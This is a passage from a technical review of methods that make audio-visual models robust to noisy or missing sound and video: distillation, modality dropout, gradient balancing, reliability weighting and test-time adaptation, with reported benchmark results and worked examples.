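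Another approach lets the model judge agreement while it is running. Hu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *CAE-AV*, address cases such as a singer who can still be heard after the camera cuts to a distant view. For each frame, their model computes the cosine g between its audio and visual features. It then divides its effort between details within the frame and information from neighbouring frames:

[w_within, w_neighbours] = softmax(λ + [g, −g])

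λ is a pair of learned preferences, and softmax turns the two results into positive weights that add up to 1. If both preferences are 0 and g is 0.8, the frame's own details get a weight of 0.83. If g is −0.2, they get 0.40 and the neighbouring frames get 0.60. The model can then use the earlier close-up of the singer to interpret the distant view.

The improvements over AVMoE, the system that Hu and colleagues extended, are small. Accuracy on questions about music videos rose from 75.7% to 76.7%. On a test of locating events in video, both systems scored 82.6%. When Hu and colleagues added only the part that uses the agreement score to their own copy of AVMoE, its score on the event test rose from 79.4% to 80.2%.

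Hu and colleagues also included a cosine alignment loss much like Hong and colleagues' first one, but applied it to every frame. This loss and the other training losses they added together left the event score unchanged and raised the music score by 0.1 points. Aligning every frame fits poorly with their aim, because it pulls sound and picture together even in frames where they disagree.

Speaker detectors can also use evidence beyond the link between one face and the soundtrack. In *Beyond Visible Speakers*, Wang and Van hamme (2026) extended ROAM-ASD to consider all visible faces together. If the woman's face is hidden but everyone else at the table is clearly silent, the voice is more likely to be hers. With 75% of the target face's track removed, this raised mAP by up to 13.3 points. A second version compares the soundtrack with an earlier recording of a person's voice, so it can detect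 that person even when the camera never shows them.

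## Training experiments with distillation

Unlike the losses in C³ASD, distillation can directly limit how far noise moves an embedding. A teacher model receives a clean clip, a student receives a corrupted version of the same clip, and training reduces the distance between their outputs:

L = ‖student(corrupted clip) − teacher(clean clip)‖²

In the earlier two-number example, noise moved an audio embedding from (1, 0) to (−3, 0). This shift does not change an alignment loss computed on clean clips. The distillation loss for the noisy clip, however, is 16, so training pushes the embedding back towards (1, 0).

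Alignment trains the audio embedding to resemble the visual one, which penalises the model for encoding a siren that sounds off screen. Distillation can preserve information that only one modality carries, because it trains the embedding of a noisy siren to resemble that of a clean one, whatever the picture shows.

Distillation can't restore information that the corruption has destroyed, however. Suppose the teacher represents "pat" as (1, 1) and "bat" as (1, −1), where the first number marks closed lips and the second separates the two consonants. If noise drowns out the sound completely and both words are equally likely, the student's best output is the average, (1, 0), which still marks closed lips but doesn't separate the consonants.

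### The side effect of modality dropout

The most common way to prepare a model for missing input is modality dropout, which blanks out one modality in part of the training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that dropout can also teach a model to neglect that modality, in *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames*.

Dai and colleagues took their data from MISP2021 and MISP2022, two collections of Mandarin conversation recorded in living rooms with a television. Speech overlaps in about 42% of the training data and 49% of the test data. Speakers' lips are often out of view, and 17% of the test segments have naturally missing frames. For their main comparison, they set those segments aside and blanked out frames themselves to control how much was missing. They blanked a continuous stretch, the whole video, or frames at regular intervals, and averaged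 the results. The noise in the sound was real, and they used only recordings from distant microphones.

The character error rates were:

| Model | Full video | 25% missing | 50% missing | 75% missing | No video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 25.13% | 25.13% | 25.13% | 25.13% | 25.13% |
| Audio and video | 21.14% | 23.77% | 25.57% | 25.87% | 26.65% |
| With dropout | 21.53% | 22.47% | 23.65% | 24.55% | 25.90% |
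| With dropout and distillation | 21.11% | 21.77% | 22.78% | 24.02% | 25.45% |
| With an audio adapter as well | 21.11% | 21.77% | 22.78% | 24.02% | 24.94% |

Adding video lowers the error rate by about four points when every frame is present. Once half the frames are missing, the fused model does worse than the audio-only recogniser, and with no video it is 1.52 points worse. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) reports the same pattern for several types of model. When one input was missing, models trained on all inputs generally did worse than models trained on a single modality, and the gap tended to be larger in models that shared more information between inputs.

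Dropout reduces the errors caused by missing video frames. It lowers the error rate from 25.57% to 23.65% when half the video is missing, but raises it by 0.39 points when the video is complete.

How much dropout raises the error rate on full video depends heavily on how many training clips lose frames. In a separate comparison, where all the fused models started from the audio-only recogniser, the error rate with full video was 21.14% without dropout, 21.72% when half the training clips had missing frames and 23.26% when all of them did. Leaving half the clips intact therefore removed almost three-quarters of the increase, without distillation.

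### Drift towards audio-only behaviour

Dai and colleagues suspected that dropout was making the fused model behave like the audio-only one. They tested this by comparing the audio-only recogniser with fused models trained at dropout rates from 0 to 0.7:

- **Error curves.** They plotted each model's error rate against the share of missing frames. The higher the dropout rate in training, the closer the curve came to the flat line of the audio-only recogniser.
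- **Transcripts.** They treated the audio-only recogniser's transcript as the correct text and scored the fused models against it. Higher dropout rates brought the transcripts closer together.
- **Internal features.** They gave both models the same complete clips and measured the cosine similarity of their intermediate features. The similarity rose with the dropout rate.

The feature comparison is the most informative, because the video was intact and the model could have used it. But it doesn't prove that the model literally drifted towards the audio-only recogniser. The fused models in the main experiments started from that trained recogniser, so a high similarity may mean that a model with little video to learn from stayed close to its starting point. In either case, the model makes less use of the lips.

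The resemblance is also incomplete. Dai and colleagues added unfamiliar babble to recordings from head-worn microphones. At −5 dB, the audio-only recogniser had an error rate of 75.76%, and the model trained with missing frames in every clip had 63.80%. Even this model, which had the largest loss on full video, still benefited a lot from the video. The final model, with distillation and the adapter, reached 55.65%. Some of this improvement must come from its milder dropout, since half of its training clips were complete.

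Dai and colleagues explain these results with their Modality Bias Hypothesis, which divides the features behind a model's decisions into those specific to sound, those specific to video and those shared by both. Dropping video in training raises the proportion specific to sound and lowers the other two. The model then works well without video because it hardly uses video even when it is available.

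The hypothesis also implies that dropping the dominant modality should have the opposite effect and may even improve results on complete input. Dai and colleagues cite examples from sentiment analysis, where text dominates. But they never measure the three proportions, so the hypothesis describes the results more than it explains them. They also found that the side effect was milder on LRS2 and LRS3, where sound and picture are cleaner. Neglecting the lips reduces a recogniser's accuracy less there, since Cappellazzo and colleagues found that removing the video barely changes the error rate on clean speech.

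### Distillation against the drift

To stop the drift, Dai and colleagues used the fused model without dropout as a teacher. The student starts as a copy of it. During training, the teacher sees every frame, while the student sees clips in which half have missing frames. They call the method Multimodal Distribution Approximation with Knowledge Distillation (MDA-KD). Its loss is:

L = 0.1 × KL(teacher, student) + 0.9 × transcription error

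A softmax rescales each model's internal features, and the KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), then measures how far the student's numbers q are from the teacher's numbers p. The divergence is 0 if the two sets of numbers are identical, and 0.20 if the teacher's are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student's are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

The student is trained to match features from the teacher's video branch, so when a frame is missing, it has to estimate that frame's contribution from neighbouring frames and the sound. This objective rewards the student for continuing to use the remaining video, which dropout alone does not do.

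Distillation lowers the error rate in every column. With full video, it brings the rate from 21.53% back to 21.11%, undoing the increase caused by dropout. With half the frames missing, it lowers the rate by a further 0.87 points. The two models otherwise had the same training, so the distillation loss probably explains the improvement.

It is less clear how the student fills in missing frames. Dai and colleagues argue that it uses the sound, because a version whose video branch received no sound did worse, at 21.38% with full video and 25.70% with no video. But their results table lists that version as trained without distillation, so the gap could come from the lack of either sound in the video branch or distillation.

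Even with distillation, the student had a slightly higher error rate without video than the audio-only recogniser (25.45% against 25.13%). Dai and colleagues closed this gap with an adapter, a small set of extra weights in the audio branch that the system switches on only when the video is entirely missing. The system then also skips the video branch, which cuts computation by about 70%. The adapter alone lowered the error rate only to 25.35%. Training it on twice as much audio, made by altering and joining recordings, brought the rate to 25.08%, and enlarging it brought the rate to 24.94%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra audio training and the larger adapter. The switch also depends on detecting that the video is missing.

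The combined system set a record on MISP2021, but *M2S-AVSR* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a better result.

### Later findings on dropout

The clearest test of which modality to drop comes from Rouditchenko, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *mWhisper-Flamingo for Multilingual Audio-Visual Noise-Robust Speech Recognition*. They added a lip-reading encoder to Whisper, a speech recogniser pretrained on 680,000 hours of audio, and varied the inputs that the decoder received in training. The word error rates below are averages for Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese in babble at 0 dB:

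| Inputs during training | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Always both | 44.6% |
| Half both, half sound only | 44.6% |
| Half both, half video only | 36.6% |
| Half both, a quarter sound only, a quarter video only | 37.7% |

Whisper without video had an error rate of 44.4%, so the model that always trained on both inputs gained nothing from seeing the lips. Removing the sound from half the examples forced the decoder to learn from the lips and cut the error rate by eight percentage points. Removing the video did no further harm, presumably because the model was already ignoring it. This fits the Modality Bias Hypothesis, and Rouditchenko and colleagues achieved the lower error rate without a teacher or a loss term that compares the modalities.

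*Towards Inclusive Communication* (2025) varied how often a model trained on sound alone, lips alone or both, and found that too much sound-only training could make recognition worse.

Dropout lowers accuracy on complete input in some tasks but not in others. In *AffectVerse* (2026), which concerns emotion recognition, a dropout rate of 0.30 shrank the loss from missing input from 5.12% to 0.66% but lowered the score with full input by 1.95%. A rate of 0.15 lowered the full-input score by only 0.57% and still removed 63% of the loss from missing input. In *PULSE* (2026), a model that recognises daily activities from body sensors scored 0.460 on complete input without dropout and 0.480 with it, a difference small enough to be chance. The risk of lower accuracy seems greatest when dropout repeatedly removes a weaker modality that the model needs in difficult conditions.

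### Corrupted input and clean targets

Blank frames are the simplest case because they are easy to detect. *Multi-Task Corrupted Prediction for Learning Robust Audio-Visual Speech Representation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses distillation to train a model to handle noise and covered mouths. Its method, CAV2vec, adds a training stage to AV-HuBERT before the model learns to transcribe speech. This stage takes 8 to 10 hours on four graphics processors, about 2% of the computation used in AV-HuBERT's original training.

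In each training clip, CAV2vec corrupts 10% to 50% of the video by pasting objects over the mouth and sometimes adding noise or blur. In most clips it also corrupts 30% to 50% of the sound with noise at −10 dB. The student then has two tasks:

L_audio = ‖student(corrupted video) − teacher(clean sound)‖²

L_video = ‖student(corrupted sound) − teacher(clean video)‖²

Each loss is computed only on the corrupted frames. Suppose a hand hides a woman's mouth while she says the word "red" in "put the red cup down". The student has to predict the teacher's representation of the clean sound of "red" from the lip movements visible before and after the word. These tasks combine distillation with alignment because the target is clean and comes from the other modality. In another task, the student fills in blanked stretches of sound and video together.

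The teacher isn't a separately trained model. Its weights are a moving average of the student's:

teacher ← η × teacher + (1 − η) × student

Here η rises from 0.99 to 0.999 during training, so the teacher changes slowly and gives the student a fairly steady target.

Kim and colleagues tested the finished recognisers on LRS3 talks with both sound and video corrupted, averaging the word error rate over four types of noise and five noise levels from −10 to 10 dB. With objects over the mouth, the error rate was 5.1% for CAV2vec, 6.0% for AV-HuBERT and 6.2% for AV-data2vec, a similar model that learns by filling in blanked frames. With hands over the mouth, which none of the models was trained on, the rates were 5.2%, 6.2% and 6.5% respectively.

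CAV2vec's gains over AV-HuBERT are largest in heavy noise. In babble at −10 dB with hands over the mouth, AV-HuBERT got 32.0% of words wrong and CAV2vec 26.6%. With clean sound, the two were almost equal, at 1.6% and 1.5%. Only parts of each clip had corrupted video, so these results don't show how well CAV2vec would work when the face stays hidden.

Most of CAV2vec's improvement over AV-HuBERT appears when the model combines two corrupted streams. In babble with no video, CAV2vec had an average error rate of 35.2%, against 35.8% for AV-HuBERT. With hands over the mouth and no sound, the rates were 36.6% and 37.2%. Each is a relative improvement of only about 2%. With both streams together, CAV2vec's error rate was 9.6%, against 11.5% for AV-HuBERT, a relative improvement of about 17%.

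### The effect of the data and the effect of the loss

A model trained on corrupted clips might become more robust regardless of its training loss. Kim and colleagues controlled for this by training AV-data2vec on the same corrupted clips for the same number of steps as CAV2vec. They also replaced CAV2vec's tasks with simpler ones. The last column averages six tests, which combine the three types of face corruption with two sets of noise recordings. The other columns use one of those sets.

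| Added training stage | Objects | Hands | Pixelated faces | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-data2vec, without the corrupted clips | 6.2% | 6.5% | 6.0% | 5.70% |
| AV-data2vec, with the corrupted clips | 5.8% | 6.0% | 5.9% | 5.40% |
| Both corrupted streams predict both clean streams | 5.3% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.08% |
| Each corrupted stream predicts its own clean version | 5.2% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.92% |
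| Each corrupted stream predicts the other clean stream (CAV2vec) | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 4.70% |

Training on corrupted clips in this stage accounts for about 0.3 points of the full one-point improvement. Having each stream predict its own clean version adds almost 0.5, and switching the targets to the other modality adds another 0.2. Clean targets therefore help beyond the effect of the corrupted clips, and most of their benefit comes from prediction within the same modality.

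However, the table understates the value of corrupted data. Every model was also trained on corrupted sound and video later, while learning to transcribe, so the table has no results for a recogniser trained without covered mouths. More corruption in the added stage also helped. When Kim and colleagues corrupted 70% of the video and 90% of the sound, CAV2vec's average error rate with objects over the mouth fell from 5.1% to 4.7%, while its rate with clean sound rose only from 1.5% to 1.6%.

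Hong and colleagues' study lacked this kind of control. The comparison supports the idea that a consistency term can fix a problem that noisy training data does not. But the term that ties sound to picture provides only about a fifth of the improvement, a small share for what C³ASD's designers consider the missing ingredient.

### When the teacher has the same noise

A related experiment with sound alone shows why the teacher's input matters. In *What Actually Makes Correlation-Based SSL Distillation Noise-Robust?*, Ritter-Gutierrez, Chen and Chng (2026) trained a small speech model (the student) to match the features of a larger one (the teacher). They tested whether a classifier could identify which of four kinds of noise a recording contained from the student's features. Guessing would give 25% accuracy, and lower accuracy means the features carry less information about the noise.

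The classifier was right 96.88% of the time when the student had trained without noise. Adding noise to the training data, with an ordinary distillation loss, lowered this to 76.98%. Replacing that loss with one that maximises the correlation between matching student and teacher features lowered it by a similar amount, to 55.02%.

In that experiment, the teacher also received noisy speech, but with a different noise sample from the student's. If s is the speech component of a feature, and n_S and n_T are the independent noise in the student and the teacher, the correlation is:

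ρ = Var(s) / √[(Var(s) + Var(n_S)) × (Var(s) + Var(n_T))]

Suppose the speech has a variance of 4, and the teacher and student each have independent noise with a variance of 1. The correlation between the two models is then 4/5 = 0.80. If the student removes its noise, the correlation rises to 4/√(4 × 5) = 0.89, which lowers the loss.

If the teacher and student receive exactly the same noise, the loss rewards the student for preserving it, because the student can reach a correlation of 1 by keeping the noise, while removing it would lower the correlation to 0.89. The experiment confirmed this, as the classifier's accuracy went back up to 95.38% with identical noise. The student's accuracy at recognising the intent of spoken commands then fell by 12.90 points in noise, compared with 2.55 points when the noise samples were independent.

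Less noisy features don't always make a model more robust. With the correlation loss alone, intent accuracy fell by 4.77 points in noise, compared with 3.74 points with the ordinary distillation loss. Adding a second term that made the student's features less redundant reduced the drop to 2.55 points. Ritter-Gutierrez and colleagues credit this term with better accuracy on clean speech, but their results suggest that it also helps in noise.

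In Dai and colleagues' method, the teacher and student received the same noisy sound but different video, so matching the teacher did not directly train the student to remove noise from the sound. CAV2vec avoids this problem because its teacher gets clean input.

### A teacher that chooses what the student sees

*Semantic Noise Reduction via Teacher-Guided Dual-Path Audio-Visual Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) combined distillation with contrastive alignment. Earlier systems of this type hide 75% of each clip and train the model both to reconstruct the hidden parts and to match the sound with the picture. Hiding that much suits reconstruction, but it may leave a silent stretch of audio and a patch of background, which are hard to match.

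TG-DP processes each clip twice. One pass hides 75% of the clip and trains reconstruction, while the other hides 50% and trains alignment. In the second pass, a teacher model receives the complete clip, and the student is trained to match the teacher's separate summaries of the sound and the picture. The student receives only the half of the patches to which the teacher gives the most attention.

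After training on 1.4 million AudioSet clips, TG-DP found the right picture for a sound on the first try in 37.1% of cases, up from 27.9% for the system it builds on. For finding the right sound for a picture, the rate rose from 35.2% to 37.4%. Distillation contributed modestly, raising the success rate on VGGSound from 29.1% to 30.3% for finding pictures and from 29.5% to 31.3% for finding sounds. Letting the teacher choose the patches, rather than choosing them at random, barely changed these rates but improved sound classification.

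Wang and colleagues call the irrelevant patches "semantic noise", but they report no tests with added noise, blur or covered objects. Hiding half of a clip in training is a form of missing input, and the results show that the student learns useful features from what remains, but not whether those features survive corruption. Maharana and colleagues found that CAV-MAE, an earlier model in the same family, lost most of its ability to match sounds with pictures when both were corrupted. The same test would be useful for TG-DP.

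### What the student inherits

Distillation helps most when the teacher's input is clean and the student's is corrupted but still contains enough evidence to reach the teacher's answer. Both CAV2vec and the recogniser by Dai and colleagues meet these conditions. The teacher need not be very accurate. In *Cross-Modal Distillation For Widely Differing Modalities* (2025), a model that recognises people by their voices improved by learning from even a fairly poor face recogniser.

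But a student also learns its teacher's biases. Dai and colleagues use the teacher to keep the student's balance between sound and video from shifting, on the assumption that this balance is good. They describe the teacher as relatively unbiased without measuring how much it relies on each modality. A teacher that made too little use of lip movements would train the student to do the same. *Private Speech Classification without Collapse* (2026) also argues that a sound-only student gains little from distillation when the teacher relies heavily on inputs that the student lacks.

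TG-DP could reinforce such a bias, because its teacher is a moving average of the student and also selects the student's input. If the teacher attends mainly to large visible objects, the student trains more on those and less on everything else, and the moving average then carries the student's bias back into the teacher.

Whether distillation passes on a shortcut would depend on what the corruption removes. For the detector that relies on the hiss of an actor's microphone, distillation would weaken the shortcut if babble drowned out the hiss in the student's input, because the student could reach the teacher's correct answer only through other cues, such as the actor's face. If the corruption covered the face and left the hiss audible, the student would be more likely to rely on the hiss. These experiments show that distillation can make damaged inputs more useful, but they don't show that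 it removes a model's reliance on fragile cues, because none of them used training data with a known shortcut.

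## Experiments with remedies that impose no consistency

Three other kinds of remedy don't need the consistency terms that alignment and distillation add to the loss. Gradient balancing changes how fast each encoder learns, reliability weighting changes how much each stream counts for a given input, and test-time adaptation keeps adjusting a trained model as new clips arrive. If these remedies make models more robust, the lack of a consistency term can't be the only reason the models are fragile.

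### Slowing the faster modality

The best-known attempt to stop the faster-learning modality from crowding out the other is OGM-GE, introduced in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (2022). If a model concatenates its features before a linear classifier, the score for each label is the sum of a part from the sound and a part from the picture. For each batch of training clips, OGM-GE works as follows:

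1. Turn each part into probabilities separately and note the probability of the correct label.
2. Add up these probabilities over the batch, and divide the leading modality's total by the other's. Call the result ρ.
3. Calculate a coefficient for the leading modality, k = 1 − tanh(α × ρ). Here α sets the strength of the correction, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1.
4. Multiply the leading encoder's gradient by k. Leave the other encoder's gradient alone.

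If the average probability of the correct label is 0.6 from the sound and 0.3 from the picture, then ρ is 2 and, with α at 0.5, k is 0.24. The audio encoder learns at about a quarter of its usual speed, which leaves more error for the visual encoder to correct. The rule is abrupt, since k drops from 1 to 0.54 as soon as one modality's average probability exceeds the other's.

Shrinking the gradient also shrinks the random variation that comes from training on small batches. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024) links this variation to better performance, which is why OGM-GE adds random noise to the gradient. On CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 short clips in which 91 actors speak with one of six emotions, slowing the leading modality gave 59.0% accuracy. Adding the noise raised this to 61.9%, so part of the improvement has little to do with balance.

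### Boosting the slower modality

Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (November 2026), in *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, speed up the weaker encoder instead. They attach a linear probe to each encoder and train it separately, so that it measures the encoder's features without changing them. Every 20 training steps, the probes learn from half of a batch and predict the labels of the other half. A running average smooths their accuracies, P. The gradient of encoder m is then multiplied by a smoothed version of:

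s = 1 + α × (P_best − P_m) / (P_best − P_worst + ε)

The strongest encoder gets a scale of 1, and no scale can exceed 2. Vo and colleagues say the boost fades as the modalities become balanced. With two modalities, however, the fraction for the weaker one is almost exactly 1 unless the gap is as small as ε, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so a gap of one percentage point produces nearly the same boost as a gap of 27.

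On CREMA-D, the training-time probes put the gap at 47 points after 25 passes through the data and 27 points at the end of ordinary training. Vo and colleagues also trained new probes on the finished encoders. The results, averaged over five runs, were:

| Training method | Accuracy with both inputs | Probe on sound | Probe on picture | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 61.59% | 58.66% | 46.13% | 12.53 |
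| Boost only | 62.72% | 57.34% | 44.60% | 12.74 |
| OGM-GE | 69.14% | 58.04% | 51.67% | 6.37 |
| OGM-GE and boost | 71.45% | 57.85% | 55.54% | 2.31 |
| InfoReg, another balancing method | 67.72% | 60.83% | 57.98% | 2.85 |

The boost helps little by itself, probably because it multiplies a gradient that is already small once the model can predict most of the labels from the sound. When OGM-GE also slows learning from the sound, the boost adds 2.31 points. When Vo and colleagues extended this comparison to 15 runs per version, the gain fell to 1.60 points (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 2.62).

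A small gap doesn't guarantee the best accuracy. InfoReg produced better sound and picture encoders than OGM-GE with the boost, but its combined accuracy was almost four points lower. Accuracy evidently also depends on how the classifier uses the features.

The training-time probes can also give the method a misleading gap between the encoders because they are evaluated on training clips. In one run with OGM-GE and the boost, the gap was still 31 points at the end of training, with the audio probe at 95%. The finished encoders from this method differed by only 2.31 points on average, so the large gap probably reflects how closely the audio encoder had fitted its training clips.

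Balancing can lower accuracy when there is little imbalance to correct. On Kinetics-Sounds, where the gap was only four points, OGM-GE lowered accuracy from 79.05% to 77.25%. On AVE, a set of about 4,000 clips of everyday events, OGM-GE with the boost lowered accuracy by 4.56 points when the encoders started from random weights. The boost alone did not lower accuracy there, so Vo and colleagues attribute the drop to the slowing.

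Vo and colleagues tested only clean inputs. On CREMA-D, balancing improves the visual encoder most. A better visual encoder could be a better backup when the sound is noisy, but these results don't show whether it is. They also warn that their method would amplify a modality that contained only noise. If one stream were badly corrupted throughout the training data, its probe would do poorly and the method would boost its encoder.

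### Critics of balance

Wei, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PDMP*, argue that the modality that performs best when trained alone should have more influence on joint training, rather than both having equal influence. To identify it, they train a separate model on each modality and compare the final accuracies. They multiply the better modality's gradient by a factor γ, usually 15. If the other modality would otherwise dominate joint training, they divide its gradient by γ. If not, they multiply it by γ too.

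| Dataset | Sound alone | Picture alone | Ordinary joint training | OGM-GE | PDMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 57.27% | 62.17% | 58.83% | 64.34% | 80.21% |
| AVE | 62.16% | 31.40% | 66.15% | 65.62% | 71.28% |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 48.67% | 52.36% | 64.97% | 66.35% | 72.18% |

On CREMA-D, the video-only model outperforms the audio-only model, but audio dominates joint training, and the combined model does worse than the video-only one. PDMP speeds up the visual encoder's training and slows the audio encoder's, as balancing does, only more strongly. This result therefore supports helping an undertrained modality, whether or not the aim is balance.

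AVE is the better test of the disagreement, because sound does better alone there and also dominates joint training. OGM-GE slows learning from the sound and slightly lowers accuracy, as Wei and colleagues predict. But PDMP multiplies both gradients by 15 here, so it doesn't prioritize either modality. Simply making all the model's training steps 15 times larger raised accuracy from 66.15% to 69.16%, more than half of PDMP's gain.

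The theoretical argument for PDMP is also weaker than Wei and colleagues suggest. They conclude that each modality's weight should be proportional to the information it carries about the label. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity, which has variance 1, with independent noise of variance 1 and 4. The best weights have a ratio of 4 to 1, but the information ratio is about 3.1 to 1, so the theory favors the better sensor by too little.

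PDMP's tests also used only clean clips. This is a particular concern because the method ranks the modalities once, before training. Sound may rank first in a quiet studio but be the worse stream in a café, and the method would already have trained the model to prioritize it.

*The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, from September 2026, is more sceptical of balancing. It tested four balancing methods on two collections of videos in which people express opinions. On the smaller, CMU-MOSI, ordinary training with sound and video reached 54.93%, while the balancing methods scored between 47.29% and 53.73%. On the larger, CMU-MOSEI, every method with the same two inputs scored within 0.6 points of ordinary training. These tests also used only clean data.

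The paper argues that balancing methods measure how quickly a modality fits the training data, not how much it helps on new data. It illustrates this with two artificial tasks, each with one modality that was quick to learn and one that was slow. In the first task, the quick modality was a genuine cue, and OGM-GE lowered test accuracy from 99.2% to 97.4% by suppressing it. In the second, the quick modality was a shortcut that predicted the label perfectly in training but not in the test. OGM-GE strongly suppressed the shortcut, but test accuracy was 10.1% with or without OGM-GE.

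Balancing did not remove the shortcut in this experiment, which is the most direct evidence on whether it can. Slowing an encoder delays the learning of a shortcut, but the model still reached 100% accuracy on its training data, so learning the slow, reliable cue could not improve that accuracy further. The experiment used one synthetic dataset, and a model might learn more from the other modality if the shortcut were milder.

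A third task required the model to combine the modalities. One input contained a random bit, and the other contained a bit indicating whether to flip it. The model needed both bits to determine which modality to trust for that example. OGM, the version without added noise, lowered accuracy from 88% to 76%. Both modalities had appeared equally unhelpful during training, so their measured contributions did not show that the model needed both.

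The paper also reports that the more useful modality varies from clip to clip. With the best single set of weights for sound, text and video, a model scored 79.88% on CMU-MOSI. Choosing the best weights for each clip would have given 88.57%. The second figure exaggerates what is possible because the weights were chosen using the correct answers, and with only two labels, one of several sets of weights will often be right by luck. Still, noise such as a passing lorry can drown out some sentences and not others, so weights that change with the input are a sensible idea for corrupted data.

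### Scoring each stream

A reliability-weighted model estimates each stream's reliability and gives the worse one less influence. AV-RelScore, a speech recogniser from 2023, scores the reliability of sound and video before combining them and was designed to work when either or both are degraded. Klement and colleagues' recogniser for conversations around a table uses a similar gate to weight the streams.

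Xue, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AD-AVSR*, describe a more recent recogniser that scores the sound with the help of the lips. At each moment, an attention layer uses the audio features to pick out relevant visual features. A small convolutional network turns the result into a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for every audio feature, where 0 means unreliable and 1 means fully reliable. The recogniser then calculates:

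adjusted audio = audio × m + audio

A score of 1 doubles the feature and a score of 0 leaves it unchanged, so the mask can't silence noise. It can only make reliable features up to twice as strong relative to noisy ones. If noise produces a feature of 3 and clear speech a feature of 1, the best possible mask gives 3 and 2, and the noise is still stronger.

AD-AVSR divides each video frame into nine regions and uses the sound to assign each region an attention weight. Because the weights always add up to 1, this method can shift attention from a covered cheek to a visible mouth, but it can't reduce the frame's overall influence, even when a hand covers all nine regions.

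A third component compares audio frames with video frames. It discards negative similarities, rescales the remaining ones to add up to 1, and keeps only those of at least 0.095. Each stream then receives information from the matching frames of the other. If no match reaches the threshold, each stream uses only its own features.

### When both scores are low

A model's behavior when both streams are corrupted depends on how it uses its reliability scores. Many simple schemes give the sound a weight of r_a / (r_a + r_v), where r_a and r_v are the reliability scores of sound and video. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 produce weights of 0.75 and 0.25. But scores of 0.1 and 0.1 produce equal weights, as 0.9 and 0.9 do, so the model combines two badly corrupted streams in the same way as two clean ones.

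A model that multiplies the features by the raw scores avoids this, because both streams then shrink. The recogniser would then probably rely more on the words it has already output, which can produce a fluent sentence that nobody said. Low scores only keep the system from favouring a bad stream over a better one, unless it can also report that it cannot recognise the speech.

In AD-AVSR, a low score leaves the audio unchanged, and the video keeps its full weight. The score also becomes less reliable when the sound and video are damaged, because the model calculates it from them. The frame-matching step has a similar weakness because it rescales the similarities before applying the threshold. If only two frames match, both equally weakly, each gets a value of 0.5 and easily passes the threshold.

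Xue and colleagues tested corrupted sound and video together, but the results say little about this case. The word error rates on LRS2, with the sound at -5 dB, were:

| Recogniser | Intact video | Patches over the face | Noise in the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformer, without reliability scores | 24.9% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| AV-RelScore | 11.3% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| AD-AVSR | 9.4% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

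Corrupting the video added less than one percentage point to every error rate, even for the recogniser with no scores. Either the damage to the video was mild or the recognisers made little use of the lips. The test therefore mostly measures resistance to noisy sound.

At that noise level, adding only the reliability mask lowered the error rate from 24.9% to 22.4%. Adding only the weighting of picture regions lowered it to 20.2%, and adding only frame matching lowered it to 16.3%. All three together lowered it to 9.4%. The mask helped least, so most of AD-AVSR's improvement doesn't come from reliability scoring.

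AD-AVSR's training loss includes only transcription errors, so the model became robust without a consistency objective. However, its architecture compares sound with picture in the frame-matching step, so the model may benefit from agreement between the streams even though training never explicitly rewards it. Training also included noisy sound at -5 dB, the hardest level in the test, and inputs with parts blanked out.

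### Adapting to the clips that arrive

Test-time adaptation starts from a finished model and updates some of its weights on the clips it meets in use. These clips have no labels, so the model needs another signal to learn from. Most methods use entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all labels. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three labels give an entropy of 0.80, while probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11. Minimising entropy makes the model more confident, which helps if its best guess is usually right but makes it more confident in its errors if that guess is usually wrong.

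Maharana and colleagues applied several of these methods to CAV-MAE, with both streams corrupted at severity 5. The model processed 16 clips at a time and made one update per batch. The methods differ in which weights they change and which clips they learn from:

- **TENT** updates the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, and learns from every clip.
- **EATA** updates the same layers, ignores clips with high entropy and gives the most confident clips the most weight.
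- **READ** updates the attention weights in the joint encoder, with a loss that takes confidence into account.
- **SuMi** updates the normalisation layers using clips it selects by the entropy of the separate and combined predictions. It also uses a loss based on the mutual information between the modalities.
- **AV2C**, Maharana and colleagues' own method, updates the same attention weights as READ but selects clips much as EATA does.

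AV2C sets an entropy limit of 0.4 × log C, where C is the number of labels. For VGGSound's 309 labels, the limit is 2.29. A clip whose prediction has entropy H below the limit gets a weight of exp(2.29 − H), so an entropy of 1 gives a weight of 3.6 and an entropy of 2 gives 1.3. Clips above the limit get no weight. AV2C also skips clips whose predictions resemble the running average of earlier predictions, to avoid learning repeatedly from near-copies.

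The table shows accuracy when the model was reset before each new type of corruption, and when it kept adapting through all 15 types:

| Method | VGGSound, reset | Kinetics-Sounds, reset | VGGSound, no reset | Kinetics-Sounds, no reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 35.54% | 58.15% | 35.54% | 58.15% |
| TENT | 19.09% | 58.30% | 0.38% | 6.88% |
| EATA | 42.98% | 61.16% | not given | not given |
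| READ | 38.74% | 62.30% | 36.98% | 33.85% |
| SuMi | 35.56% | 60.94% | 32.90% | 17.79% |
| AV2C | 44.06% | 62.33% | 42.31% | 59.75% |

AV2C recovers 28% of the accuracy that CAV-MAE loses to corruption on VGGSound and 14% on Kinetics-Sounds. It does this without new labels or changes to the original training, so some of the loss comes from weights that don't suit the corrupted inputs.

On VGGSound, the choice of which clips to adapt on seems to matter more than the choice of which weights to update. TENT and EATA update the same layers, but EATA also selects clips, which turns a large loss into a gain of over seven points. Updating the attention weights too, as AV2C does, adds only about one more point.

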